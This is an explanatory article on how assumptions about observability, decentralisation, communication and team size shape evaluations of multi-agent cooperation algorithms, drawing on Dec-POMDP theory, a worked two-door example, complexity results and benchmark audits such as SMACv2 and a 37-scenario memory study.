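# Evaluating cooperation algorithms in realistic settings: how assumptions about observability, decentralisation and scale shape the results

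## What a cooperation test contains and which assumptions it makes

A cooperation algorithm is a learning rule, decision rule or incentive scheme meant to bring several AI agents to outcomes that are good for the group. Researchers test such algorithms mostly in simulation. They build an artificial world, called the environment, put agents into it, train or instruct them, and measure how well the group does. They have to decide how much each agent sees, who trains it, how many others it meets, and whether it has met them before. These decisions are evaluation assumptions, and they may not hold where people later use the algorithm.

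### Two kinds of task

With *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) released a simulated warehouse that has since become a standard test. The floor is a grid. A robot can move forward, turn, and load or unload a shelf, and it sees only the three-by-three block of cells around it. It has to find a requested shelf, carry it to a workstation and return it afterwards. The two to four robots all receive the same reward, and only for a completed delivery. This makes it a common-payoff task, in which no robot can gain at another's expense. The only problem between them is coordination, such as keeping the aisles clear and not sending two robots after one shelf.

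*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses as its leading example an online service that limits how many requests it will answer and is shared by many AI assistants, each working for a different user. An assistant serves its own user best by sending as many requests as it can, but if too many assistants do so, the service slows down for everyone. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if they all do. The problem can also arise when all the agents have the same owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an organisation that gives its agents a shared pool of service credits each day. The agents use up the pool early, and even those that used little have to stop.

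The public goods game, one of the games that Willis and colleagues use, illustrates the conflict. Each of $n$ players either keeps one unit or puts it into a pot, which is multiplied by $k$ and shared equally among all players. With $n=4$ and $k=2$, each player ends up with 2 units if everyone contributes and 1 if no one does. If only one player free-rides, that player gets 2.5 units and the others get 1.5 each. Contributing lowers a player's payoff by half a unit, whatever the others do.

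### The formal model

For common-payoff tasks the standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Partially observable" means that an agent receives only part of the information about the state of its world. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the full definition, which in slightly simplified notation is the tuple

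$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, \{\Omega_i\}, O, R, \gamma \rangle .$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| $I$ | the set of $n$ agents | the robots |
| $S$ | the possible states of the world | where every robot and shelf is, and which shelves are on request |
| $A_i$ | the actions open to agent $i$ | move forward, turn, load or unload |
| $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ | the probability that the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ turns state $s$ into $s'$ | a robot advances one cell unless something blocks it |
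| $\Omega_i$ and $O(\mathbf{o} \mid s', \mathbf{a})$ | the observations agent $i$ can receive, and the probability of each joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ | the contents of the nine cells around the robot |
| $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ | one reward for the whole team | positive for a delivery, otherwise zero |
| $\gamma$ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | how much more an early delivery counts than a late one |

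Since a robot does not see the state, it may need to remember what it saw before. Its policy $\pi_i$ is therefore a rule that maps its history, the record of its own past observations and actions, to its next action or to probabilities over actions. The policies of all agents together form the joint policy $\pi$. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, one run of the task from start to finish, and the team's aim is the joint policy with the highest expected return:

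$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right].$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a delivery a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. In the worst case, finding the best joint policy is far harder than it would be if every agent saw the whole state.

The tuple already contains some assumptions. The number of agents $n$ is constant, so modelling a fleet that grows during the shift requires additions to the model. All agents act at the same time steps. *SMACv2* (2022), a benchmark built on combat scenes from the game StarCraft II, uses a version of the tuple in which all agents also share one set of actions.

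Describing the shared online service requires changing only one entry in the model, replacing the common reward function $R$ with a separate function $R_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ for each agent. The model then becomes a partially observable stochastic game, of which the Dec-POMDP is the special case $R_1 = \dots = R_n$. Each agent now has its own expected return, and a change that raises one agent's return may lower another's, so the experimenter has to choose a measure of welfare, or how well the whole group does. The usual choice is the sum of all agents' rewards.

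### From environment to score

The experimenter first chooses an environment, which involves assumptions about what agents can see and how stable their world is. The nine-cell view in the warehouse is one such assumption. In the games of Willis and colleagues, players are anonymous, cannot talk, and learn only how many players cooperated in the previous round. Another experimenter could just as reasonably have let them see what each player did.

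A test also specifies the agents and how many there are. Two to four robots suit a benchmark that has to run thousands of times. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues, 2022) addresses the commercial version of the problem, in which dozens of robots work alongside human pickers. The agents need not be trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from reward. They can also be language-model agents, programs in which a large language model reads a text description of its situation and chooses what to do, usually with added software that gives it tools and a memory. Designers steer these agents mainly by choosing the model and writing its instructions, and many tests involve no training in the environment.

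Where agents do train, the assumption concerns who controls them. Under independent learning, each agent learns from its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. This requires no central controller, but as Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, each agent's environment keeps changing because the others are learning too. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) reduces this problem. The training procedure may use information from all agents, even the true state, and in the test each agent acts on its own observations. Two algorithms that recur in this literature, IPPO and MAPPO, illustrate the difference. Both adjust policies with proximal policy optimisation, but during training IPPO estimates how promising a situation is from what one agent has observed, while MAPPO uses the full state. CTDE requires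 a simulator, or an operator with access to every agent, which is plausible for one company's robots but not for assistants that belong to strangers. Without a central training phase, as Amato notes, agents have to learn separately, in live interaction.

The training budget also involves an assumption about simulator speed. In the warehouse, Papoudakis and colleagues gave algorithms that can reuse old experience 4 million steps and the others 40 million, which they consider fair as long as the simulator is reasonably fast. Giving some algorithms ten times as many steps would be hard to defend on physical robots, where every step takes time and wears out parts.

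During a test, an agent's co-players, the other agents in the environment, are usually the partners it trained with. This is called self-play, and it assumes that deployed agents will meet only those partners. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2024), a benchmark based on a cooking game, adds cross-play, with partners from separate training runs, and ad hoc teamwork, with partners the agent has never met. Testing with unfamiliar partners matters because agents that train together develop conventions, arbitrary agreements that work only with partners who share them. If two robots have learned always to pass on the left, a third that learned to pass on the right will block them, even if each performs well in self-play.

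Next the experimenter computes a score. Papoudakis and colleagues paused training 41 times, ran 100 test episodes at each pause, and repeated the procedure from five random starting points. Among other figures, they reported the average return at the best of the 41 pauses. A single score like this can hide differences in how teams behave. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) compared pairs of algorithms in a task where agents divide up jobs scattered over a map, and where an agent loses a turn if a nearer one has picked the same job. The two returns were within 1% of each other in 121 of 276 comparisons, but in 38 of those 121, one team lost at least twice as many turns as the other. Measures of behaviour can also mislead on their own. In a warehouse with four robots, Cardei and colleagues found that MAPPO's robots almost never blocked one another but delivered only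 0.12 shelves per episode. IPPO's robots blocked one another about fourteen times as often and delivered 2.7.

In a social dilemma, the score needs to be chosen even more carefully. Willis and colleagues rescale total reward so that 0 is the worst total the game allows and 1 is the best. In one of their games, the group averts a disaster if at least half of its members contribute. Total reward is highest when exactly half contribute, since any further contribution is wasted. It is lowest when the group falls one contributor short, which is worse than if nobody had contributed. Counting cooperative acts instead would rank the groups differently.

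The last part of a cooperation test is the comparison with baselines. Papoudakis and colleagues compared nine learning algorithms with one another, which helps a researcher choose one to build on. Krnjaic and colleagues compared their own algorithm with the hand-written rules that the industry already uses, and reported that it achieved higher picking rates. Only the second comparison is of much use to a warehouse operator who is thinking of replacing those rules.

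### Three questions behind the word "realistic"

People may call such a test unrealistic for any of three reasons, and addressing one does not address the others.

They may mean that the test does not resemble deployment. Anyone who knows the real setting can largely check this by comparing the two. For example, the test has four robots where the real warehouse has dozens, and the benchmark warehouse has no people in it.

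A cooperation test may not measure cooperation, and inspecting the test is a poor way to find out. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the social science term "construct validity" to AI, defining it as whether benchmarks measure the concepts they purport to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a perfectly repeatable score can still lack this validity. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 popular scenarios that are supposed to require agents to remember and to infer what they cannot see. In more than half of them, memoryless policies, which use only the current observation, did as well as policies with memory. Papoudakis and colleagues list rare rewards as the main difficulty of the warehouse task, so a low score there may mean only that the robots seldom happened to complete a first delivery while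 learning, and have had little opportunity to show whether they can coordinate.

Cooperation in language models is hard to test in both simple and complex settings. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that results from simple games generalise badly, partly because the games are famous and probably appear in the training data, and that cooperativeness is hard to distinguish from general reasoning ability in complex scenarios. An agent too inept to pursue its own interest can look cooperative, and making the simulation more detailed does not fix this.

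Or they may mean that the algorithms would rank differently under other assumptions. Only experiments can settle this, and the ranking can change even when a test passes on the other two counts. In a foraging task with three agents, Cardei and colleagues found that MAPPO and IPPO did about equally well when agents saw everything, but MAPPO did better under partial observability. In their four-robot warehouse, also partially observable, IPPO did much better. The foraging result points to observability, because the task otherwise stayed the same. The warehouse result can't be attributed to any one difference, since the task, the reward and the number of agents all changed. Evaluators more often check whether a ranking holds across tasks, which is a weaker property than holding across assumptions. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that its ranking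 of 24 entries hardly changed on tasks held back from the public set, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88 (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse). This means about 6% of pairs changed places. The result doesn't show whether the ranking would hold with a different kind of teammate.

### Where the concern comes from

Much of the current interest in testing cooperation goes back to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, December 2020). The paper led to a $15 million foundation for research on these problems, according to GovAI's page on it. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues observed that the best-known successes of multi-agent research, in chess, Go and poker, came from games of pure conflict, which leave no room for cooperation. From citation patterns, they estimated that such games drew 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers,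 against 2% in economics. They asked for more work on mixed motives alongside pure common interest, and for environments in which cooperative capabilities are "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable". These four requirements mostly concern whether a test measures cooperation, and none of them requires the test to resemble deployment.

In a later review of the field, *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should also judge algorithms by "the assumptions under which they remain applicable". They name a fixed number of agents, central access to information, synchronised updates, a shared reward, stable observations and familiar partners as the usual assumptions. They want the evaluator to specify the condition the algorithm was trained for, the condition of the test, the one assumption that differs between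 them, how much further learning is allowed, and the measure of success or failure. For the warehouse, this could mean training with four robots, testing with eight on the same floor with no further learning, and reporting the change in deliveries per robot. If deliveries fall sharply, the evaluator has found a limit to where the algorithm applies, which in Hu and colleagues' view does not make it worthless. They do not ask every algorithm to cope with the loss of all the usual assumptions, and they decline to rank benchmarks by realism alone.

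## How the same task changes when one assumption changes

A small constructed task lets us change one assumption at a time and calculate the effect exactly. A team of agents faces two doors, and a prize is equally likely to be behind either one. Each agent gets a private signal, "left" or "right", which is correct with probability 0.8, independently of the other agents' signals. All agents then simultaneously choose to go left, go right or wait. The team receives 10 if everyone goes to the correct door, 3 if everyone waits, and −10 in every other case, including when everyone goes to the wrong door. The episode ends after this decision. All agents share the reward, so this is a common-payoff task.

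### Two agents

If both agents can see where the prize is, they go there and receive 10.

Suppose they see only their signals, but can pool them before choosing. The signals agree with probability 0.68: both are correct with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04. When they agree, they are right about 94% of the time, so going is worth about 8.8 on average and beats waiting. When they disagree, each door is equally likely, so going together is worth 0 and the agents should wait. The value of this policy is

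$$0.64 \times 10 + 0.04 \times (-10) + 0.32 \times 3 = 6.96 .$$

Now suppose the agents can't share their signals, and each goes where its own signal points. They both reach the correct door with probability 0.64 and receive −10 otherwise:

$$0.64 \times 10 + 0.36 \times (-10) = 2.8 .$$

This is worse than always waiting, which yields 3. An algorithm whose agents learn to act on their signals would therefore beat one whose agents learn to wait if the test made the prize visible or pooled the signals, but would lose if the signals were private. The doors, rewards and signal accuracy are the same in all three tests.

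With private signals, the best joint policy is for both agents always to wait. Each agent picks one of three actions for each of two signals, so it has nine deterministic policies, such as going left on a "left" signal and waiting otherwise. Checking all 81 pairs of these policies is enough, because *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) proves that at least one optimal joint policy is always deterministic. The private signals therefore do not help this team, and a blind policy, which receives no observations, does as well as any other.

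A slightly more accurate sensor would remove the reversal, because 2.8 is only just below 3. Two agents that follow signals of accuracy $p$ earn $20p^2 - 10$, which exceeds 3 once $p$ is above about 0.806.

The agents get most of the benefit of communication from a single message. If one agent tells the other its signal and both follow it, they earn 6, which is 3 more than without communication. A second message adds only 0.96. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) reports a similar pattern on established benchmark problems, where one agent controlling the whole team from its own observations often did about as well as a controller with access to every agent's observations.

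### More agents

With $n$ agents that each follow a private signal, all of them must be right at once, which happens with probability $0.8^n$. The value is

$$20 \times 0.8^n - 10 .$$

If the agents pool their signals, they can go together to the door that most signals favour. For three agents, the majority is right with probability $0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$, which gives a value of 7.92.

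| Agents | Prize visible | Signals pooled | Each follows its own signal | Best possible with private signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.96 | 2.80 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.92 | 0.24 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 8.84 | −3.45 | 3 |

Adding an agent gives a team more evidence if the agents pool their signals, but adds another chance of a mistake if they act on private signals. Whether the task gets easier or harder as the team grows therefore depends on what the experimenter lets the agents see.

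The last column stays at 3 because a larger team can never do better than a pair of its members would on their own. The whole team can agree only if those two agree. The gap is also no longer small, since five agents would need signals with an accuracy of about 0.917 for following them to beat waiting.

The reward rule matters as well. If the team received 10 whenever most agents went to the correct door, and −10 otherwise, three agents following private signals would earn 7.92, the same as if they had pooled them. Large teams do so badly with private signals because a single stray agent is enough to incur a penalty. Designers who add agents to an existing benchmark also have to choose a reward rule. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) extends a related two-door problem to any number of agents. The maximum reward stays at 20 whatever the size of the team. The penalty for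 opening the wrong door falls from 100 if one agent does so to 50 if all do, so one agent's mistake brings the same penalty in a team of ten as in a team of two.

### More than one decision

The decentralised tiger problem is a standard test for planning algorithms. Two agents stand before two doors, with a treasure behind one and a tiger behind the other. At each step, an agent can open either door or listen. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. Neither agent sees what the other does or hears, so each has to judge both when it has heard enough to choose a door and when its partner will have heard enough.

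Oliehoek and colleagues use this and similar problems to compare different assumptions about information. They prove that the value of the best policy can't fall as information improves:

$$V_{\text{private}} \le V_{\text{shared one step late}} \le V_{\text{pooled}} \le V_{\text{state visible}} .$$

In the constructed task, these values are 3, 3, 6.96 and 10 for two agents. Sharing signals one step late doesn't help there, because the agents have already made their only decision. The ordering applies to the best possible policies, and results from a learning algorithm that fails to find them may not follow it.

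Planning under a false assumption can reduce the reward that agents earn. In a four-step version of the tiger problem, Oliehoek and colleagues tested a planner that estimated future rewards as if the agents would see the true state at the next step. Its agents opened a door after two matching sounds and earned 3.19 on average. The best policy is to listen three times and open a door only if all three sounds match, which earns 4.80. A planner that assumed the agents would pool their observations found this policy, although that assumption was also false.

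### How hard it is to find the best policy

Assumptions about information affect how much computation it takes to find the policy, as well as the values a team can achieve, described above. Complexity theorists study this by turning the planning problem into a yes-or-no question: is there a policy whose expected return over a given number of steps is at least $K$? They then ask how the worst-case time or memory needed to answer it grows with the size of the task's description.

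The complexity class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though this may take a very long time. NEXP contains those whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

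Planning is P-complete for a single controller that sees the whole state and PSPACE-complete for one that has only partial information. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that planning for agents with separate information is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents and fewer steps than there are states. Nobody knows whether P and PSPACE differ, but P and NEXP provably do, so no algorithm can solve every decentralised problem in polynomial time.

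The proof helps explain why separate information makes the task so hard. It starts from the puzzle of deciding whether a square board of a given size can be filled with certain types of tile, given rules about which types may lie next to each other. A board with a million squares along each side has a trillion squares, but writing down its size takes only 20 binary digits, so a short description can specify an enormous puzzle. Bernstein and colleagues convert any such puzzle into a task for two agents. Each agent learns one random location on the board and has to name a tile for it, without knowing the other's location. The team loses reward if both have the same location and name different tiles, or if their locations are neighbours and the tiles break a rule. To be sure of avoiding a penalty, both must answer from one valid tiling of the whole board, fixed in advance, so finding a perfect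 joint policy means solving the puzzle. If the agents could tell each other their locations, they would only need to choose two tiles that fit those locations.

In this task, the two agents' combined observations always reveal the state. Dividing that information between the agents is therefore enough to cause the jump in complexity.

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, work out what communication changes. Planning is complete for the class shown in each cell:

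| Messages | Each agent sees the state | Only pooled observations reveal the state | Even pooled observations leave the state uncertain | Agents observe nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or at a cost | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

Free messages lower the complexity because sharing every observation is then optimal. A team that shares everything can work out what a team that shares less would do, and do the same. The team can then plan as if it were one agent that receives all the observations. This result assumes that messages arrive instantly and without errors, and that each agent can send its whole observation.

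The planning problem in the last column is easier, but that doesn't necessarily make the team better off. Pynadath and Tambe point out that switching off all sensors lowers the complexity from NEXP to NP, but would usually lower the reward too.

When sending messages reduces the team's reward, the agents also have to plan when to send them and what silence means. Suppose each message in the two-door task reduces the reward by 1. Two agents that always send their signals earn 6.96 − 2 = 4.96. If each sends a message only when its signal is "left", the other can infer from silence that the signal was "right". The agents still share everything but send one message on average instead of two, and earn 5.96. In the worst case, planning with messages that reduce the reward is as hard as planning without messages, and Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*,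 found this for every class of decentralised problem they studied.

### How the problem grows

A team of $n$ agents with $a$ actions each has $a^n$ joint actions. In the two-door task, where each agent has three actions, there are 9 joint actions for two agents, 59,049 for ten and about 3.5 billion for twenty. This growth affects even a central controller that sees everything. Its planning time may be polynomial in the size of the task's description, but a description that lists every transition probability needs an entry for every joint action in every state, so its size grows exponentially with the number of agents.

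The number of policies grows faster still when agents make several decisions, because a policy must specify an action for every sequence of observations an agent might have received. With $|\Omega|$ possible observations per step and $h$ steps, the number of deterministic joint policies is

$$a^{\,n(|\Omega|^h - 1)/(|\Omega| - 1)} .$$

The tiger problem, with two agents, three actions and two observations, has about 4.8 million possible joint policies for three steps and about $2 \times 10^{14}$ for four. Oliehoek and colleagues' search algorithm can discard most of these policies without evaluating them. Even with its most effective setting, its running time rose from 0.02 seconds for three steps to 53 minutes for four.

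Assuming that agents are interchangeable can also limit how fast the problem grows as agents are added. In the two-door task, only the number of agents that go left matters. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions, but only 66 possible counts of how many agents take each action. Karabulut and Braun (2026) build on this idea in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*. They show that counting actions and observations shrinks the model but greatly increases the number of policies, because each policy then has to react to every possible combination of counts. They therefore count how many agents follow each policy. With twelve interchangeable agents and eight possible policies each, this leaves 50,388 combinations instead of about 69 billion. The computation required then grows polynomially with the number of agents, as long as the agents fall into a small, fixed number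 of groups with identical members. A benchmark with identical robots meets this condition, but a fleet in which every robot has different abilities does not.

### Why a hard class can contain easy benchmarks

Papers on cooperative learning often cite the NEXP result as a reason to think their problem is hard. The result concerns the whole family of tasks that the Dec-POMDP model can describe. It implies that every algorithm will be slow on some of these tasks as they grow, but it doesn't identify which ones. A benchmark contains a few tasks of fixed size, which may all be easy. Tessera and colleagues make the same distinction before testing whether popular scenarios require memory.

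The two-door task with private signals belongs to this family. With twenty agents it has about $10^{19}$ deterministic joint policies, but always waiting can be proved optimal for any team of two or more with a short argument. An algorithm could therefore score the maximum of 3 without reasoning about hidden information or about its partners.

Easy cases often come from structure that the general model doesn't assume. Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of two robots that try to meet on a grid without being able to see each other. The robots are independent if neither one's actions affect how the other moves or what it observes, and for some classes of goal-directed problems with this kind of structure, Goldman and Zilberstein provide polynomial-time algorithms. If both robots can push the same obstacle, they are no longer independent. Removing randomness also helps. *Scalable Solution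 Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) presents a planner for tasks with no randomness in actions or observations, along with two benchmarks that scale to millions of states. The tiger problem has only two states, so the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty.

Approximate methods can do well on particular tasks, although in the worst case guaranteeing a near-optimal solution is as hard as finding the best one. In *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026) restrict each agent to a small memory and improve one agent's policy at a time. Their method runs in polynomial time and came close to the best known results on several standard problems.

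A task can also be hard for a learning algorithm even when its solution is simple. Suppose five agents in the two-door task have learned to follow their private signals, which earns them an average of −3.45. They would earn 3 if they all waited, but the team always gets −10 if only one agent waits, so no agent can improve the result by changing its own policy. Sinha and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a game in which two agents receive 2 if both choose the first option, 6 if both choose the second, and −10 if they differ. If both start by choosing the first option 90% of the time and then take turns picking their best response, they settle on 2. From the same start, agents that were made to temporarily favour high but unlikely rewards reached 6.

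## What agents can see of their environment

Hiding information from agents does not always test how well they cope without it. In the two-door task with private signals, for example, a team reaches the top score by ignoring its signals and waiting.

Hidden information does not always matter. Suppose a warehouse robot sees only the nine cells around it. If customers order the same shelves in the same sequence every day, the robot can memorise a route and needs no sensors. If every cell has a sign pointing to the right shelf, the robot can follow the signs without remembering anything. And if nobody can find out which shelf the next customer will order, no policy can use that information. *SMACv2* therefore calls partial observability meaningful only when one agent observes something that another needs for a decision but does not know and cannot infer from its own observation. For example,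 one robot may see a blocked aisle that a distant robot is about to enter. Partners can also have hidden rewards and intentions, which raise separate problems.

### Battles that agents could memorise

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) was for several years perhaps the most popular test of cooperative reinforcement learning. In each of its 14 scenarios, a small army fights one controlled by the game's built-in AI. Each agent controls one unit, sees only what is within its sight range and can't send messages. By 2023, the best algorithms won almost every battle in most scenarios.

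*SMACv2* tested whether agents had to see anything to win. It compared a closed-loop policy, which received the usual observations plus the time step, with an open-loop policy, which received only the time step and the agent's identity number. The open-loop policy could therefore learn what to do at each step but could not react to allies or enemies. Both learned with MAPPO. On maps that the open-loop MAPPO policy did not completely solve, the researchers also tried QMIX, a CTDE algorithm that estimates the value of joint actions.

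The open-loop MAPPO policies did as well as the closed-loop ones on several maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z. On 8m_vs_9m, observing the environment helped a lot, but open-loop policies still won often. At least one of the two algorithms learned a good open-loop policy on all but four maps.

This was possible because SMAC's armies start every battle with the same units in the same places, and little that follows is random. In a task with a fixed starting state and no randomness, at least one fixed sequence of actions is optimal, since the agents learn nothing from their observations that they could not have known in advance. Sight ranges in SMAC also exceed attack ranges, and the armies start close together, so a unit can usually see every enemy it could shoot at and rarely needs to know what a teammate sees.

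The new benchmark, SMACv2, randomises each army's unit types and starting positions. In some battles the enemy's positions mirror the team's, and in others the enemy surrounds the team. SMACv2 also replaces SMAC's uniform sight and attack ranges with ranges that differ by unit type. Open-loop policies failed to learn a good strategy on any of the new maps, including those where QMIX and MAPPO often won.

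These changes force agents to use their observations, but agents may still not need any information that only a teammate can see. The paper therefore adds a harder variant, in which the first unit to spot an enemy can keep seeing it, but each teammate has only a probability $p$ of being able to see that enemy for the rest of the battle. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some maps with $p=1$, but struggled to reach even modest win rates with $p=0$. Setting $p=0.5$ was about as hard as $p=0$.

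SMAC normally gives each agent a list of its available actions, which includes an attack only if the target is in range. Hiding enemies made little difference to the results when agents had this list, so the designers also had to remove it.

### Partners that agents could memorise

Agents that train together can also learn to predict one another without observing one another. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a task called the Prediction Game. At each step, each of four agents sees the previous actions of its two neighbours, then chooses an action and predicts what the other three will choose. The agents share a reward for correct predictions, so the task appears to require close attention to others.

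The researchers trained agents with IPPO from 10 random starting points. Some agents had memory and some did not, and blind versions of both received no input, not even their own past actions. After training, the researchers replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed rules.

| Policy | With training partners | With two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Observations and memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
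| Observations, no memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, network with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, network without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did well because all four agents were learning. An unpredictable agent lowers the whole team's reward, so each has a reason to settle into a simple pattern of actions that the others can memorise. This convention makes the observations redundant. The agents that could see had learned much the same shortcut, and they did no better than the blind ones when the partners changed. Some of the drop in performance was unavoidable, because the fixed partners started each episode at a random point in a cycle and no agent could be certain of their first actions.

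Training from the start with two fixed partners had a very different effect. Each fixed partner repeated one action for a set number of steps, then moved on to the next in a loop. Suppose a partner plays 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and so on. If an agent without memory has just seen a 1, its best guess for the next action is another 1, which is right two times out of three. An agent with memory can count the repetitions. A blind agent doesn't know where in the loop the episode began.

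In this experiment, agents with memory learned to predict their partners well, memoryless agents did worse and blind agents failed. The fixed partners never became easier to predict, so the learning agents had to adapt to them, and they could tell what those partners were doing only from their observations. Because the same kinds of network had not used their observations in the first experiment, Tessera and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the design of the task rather than to a limit of the learning method.

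They found signs of a similar weakness in MaBrax, an established benchmark in which several agents each control part of one simulated robot body and try to move it forward. Blind agents, which weren't even given the time step, still earned what the researchers call non-trivial returns on some bodies.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

In their 2026 audit, Tessera and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in 37 scenarios. Three came from MPE, a set of simple tasks with moving particles. Twelve came from SMAX, a faster reimplementation of SMAC, and of these, nine used maps in the original style and three used maps in the style of SMACv2. Five came from MaBrax, one was the card game Hanabi, and 16 came from two versions of the cooking game Overcooked.

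The audit first compares policies with and without memory. For each pair of training runs with the same algorithm and random seed, it computes

$$\Delta = J(\pi_{\text{memory}}) - J(\pi_{\text{memoryless}}).$$

The researchers trained IPPO and MAPPO agents from 10 seeds and used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences were reliably above zero.

A positive difference shows that memory helped, but not what the agents used it for. The audit therefore also measures how far their actions depend on different kinds of information. These measures use entropy, $\mathbb{H}(Y)$, which is the uncertainty about a quantity $Y$. A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of one bit. Conditional mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about $Y$ from learning $X$, for someone who already knows $Z$:

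$$\mathbb{I}(X;Y \mid Z) = \mathbb{H}(Y \mid Z) - \mathbb{H}(Y \mid X,Z).$$

Let $o_t^i$ and $a_t^i$ be agent $i$'s observation and action at step $t$, and $\tau_{t-1}^i$ its history up to the previous step. Let $k_t^i$ stand for everything agent $i$ knows when it acts, which is that history together with its current observation. In slightly simplified notation, the measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Question it is meant to answer |
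|---|---|---|
| Observation–action relevance | $\mathbb{I}(o_t^i; a_t^i)$ | How well does an agent's current observation predict its action? |
| History–action relevance | $\mathbb{I}(\tau_{t-1}^i; a_t^i \mid o_t^i)$ | How much does its history add to that prediction? |
| Private information flow | $\mathbb{I}(k_t^i; a_t^j \mid k_t^j)$ | Does agent $i$'s information help predict agent $j$'s action, beyond what $j$ knows? |
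| Action–action coupling | $\mathbb{I}(a_t^i; a_t^j \mid o_t^i, o_t^j)$ | Are simultaneous actions related in a way that current observations don't explain? |
| Directed action information | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{I}(\tau_{t-1}^i; a_t^j \mid \tau_{t-1}^j)$ | Over an episode of $T$ steps, does agent $i$'s past help predict what $j$ does next? |

The audit divides each value by the uncertainty about the action before the extra information is known, which gives a share between 0 and 1. In the warehouse, a robot that follows arrows on the floor would have high observation–action relevance. If it turns left at a junction because it passed the requested shelf a minute ago, its history adds information. Two robots that always pass a doorway in the same order, whatever they currently see, show action–action coupling. If one robot tends to go where another has just been, directed action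 information is high.

Estimates of these quantities can be above zero even when no relationship exists. To check for this, the researchers shuffled each agent's actions within each episode and recomputed the measures. They counted a dependence as present if the real value exceeded the average shuffled value for any agent under any combination of algorithm and network. Chance alone can sometimes meet this lenient test, so a finding that a dependence is absent is stronger evidence than a finding that it is present.

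| Scenarios | Memory helped | Private information flow | Action–action coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original style | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2 style | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
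| OvercookedV2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

Memory significantly improved returns in 16 of the 37 scenarios, although history–action relevance exceeded the shuffled average in all 37. The simplest explanation is that agents in the other 21 tracked information that was of no use. In MaBrax, for instance, a joint's current angle and speed may be all an agent needs to choose the next movement.

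But some of these results may come from poor training. On one MaBrax body, the four-legged "ant", policies with memory earned about 1,000 points less than memoryless ones. A policy with memory can do anything a memoryless one can, so the loss suggests that it was harder to train. The Hanabi results are also hard to interpret. Players see their partners' cards but must infer their own from hints, which seems to require memory. Tessera and colleagues conclude that IPPO and MAPPO failed to use memory well in this game. In their 2025 Hanabi experiments, however, each observation included the whole discard pile, which left less to remember.

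### What the information measures can establish

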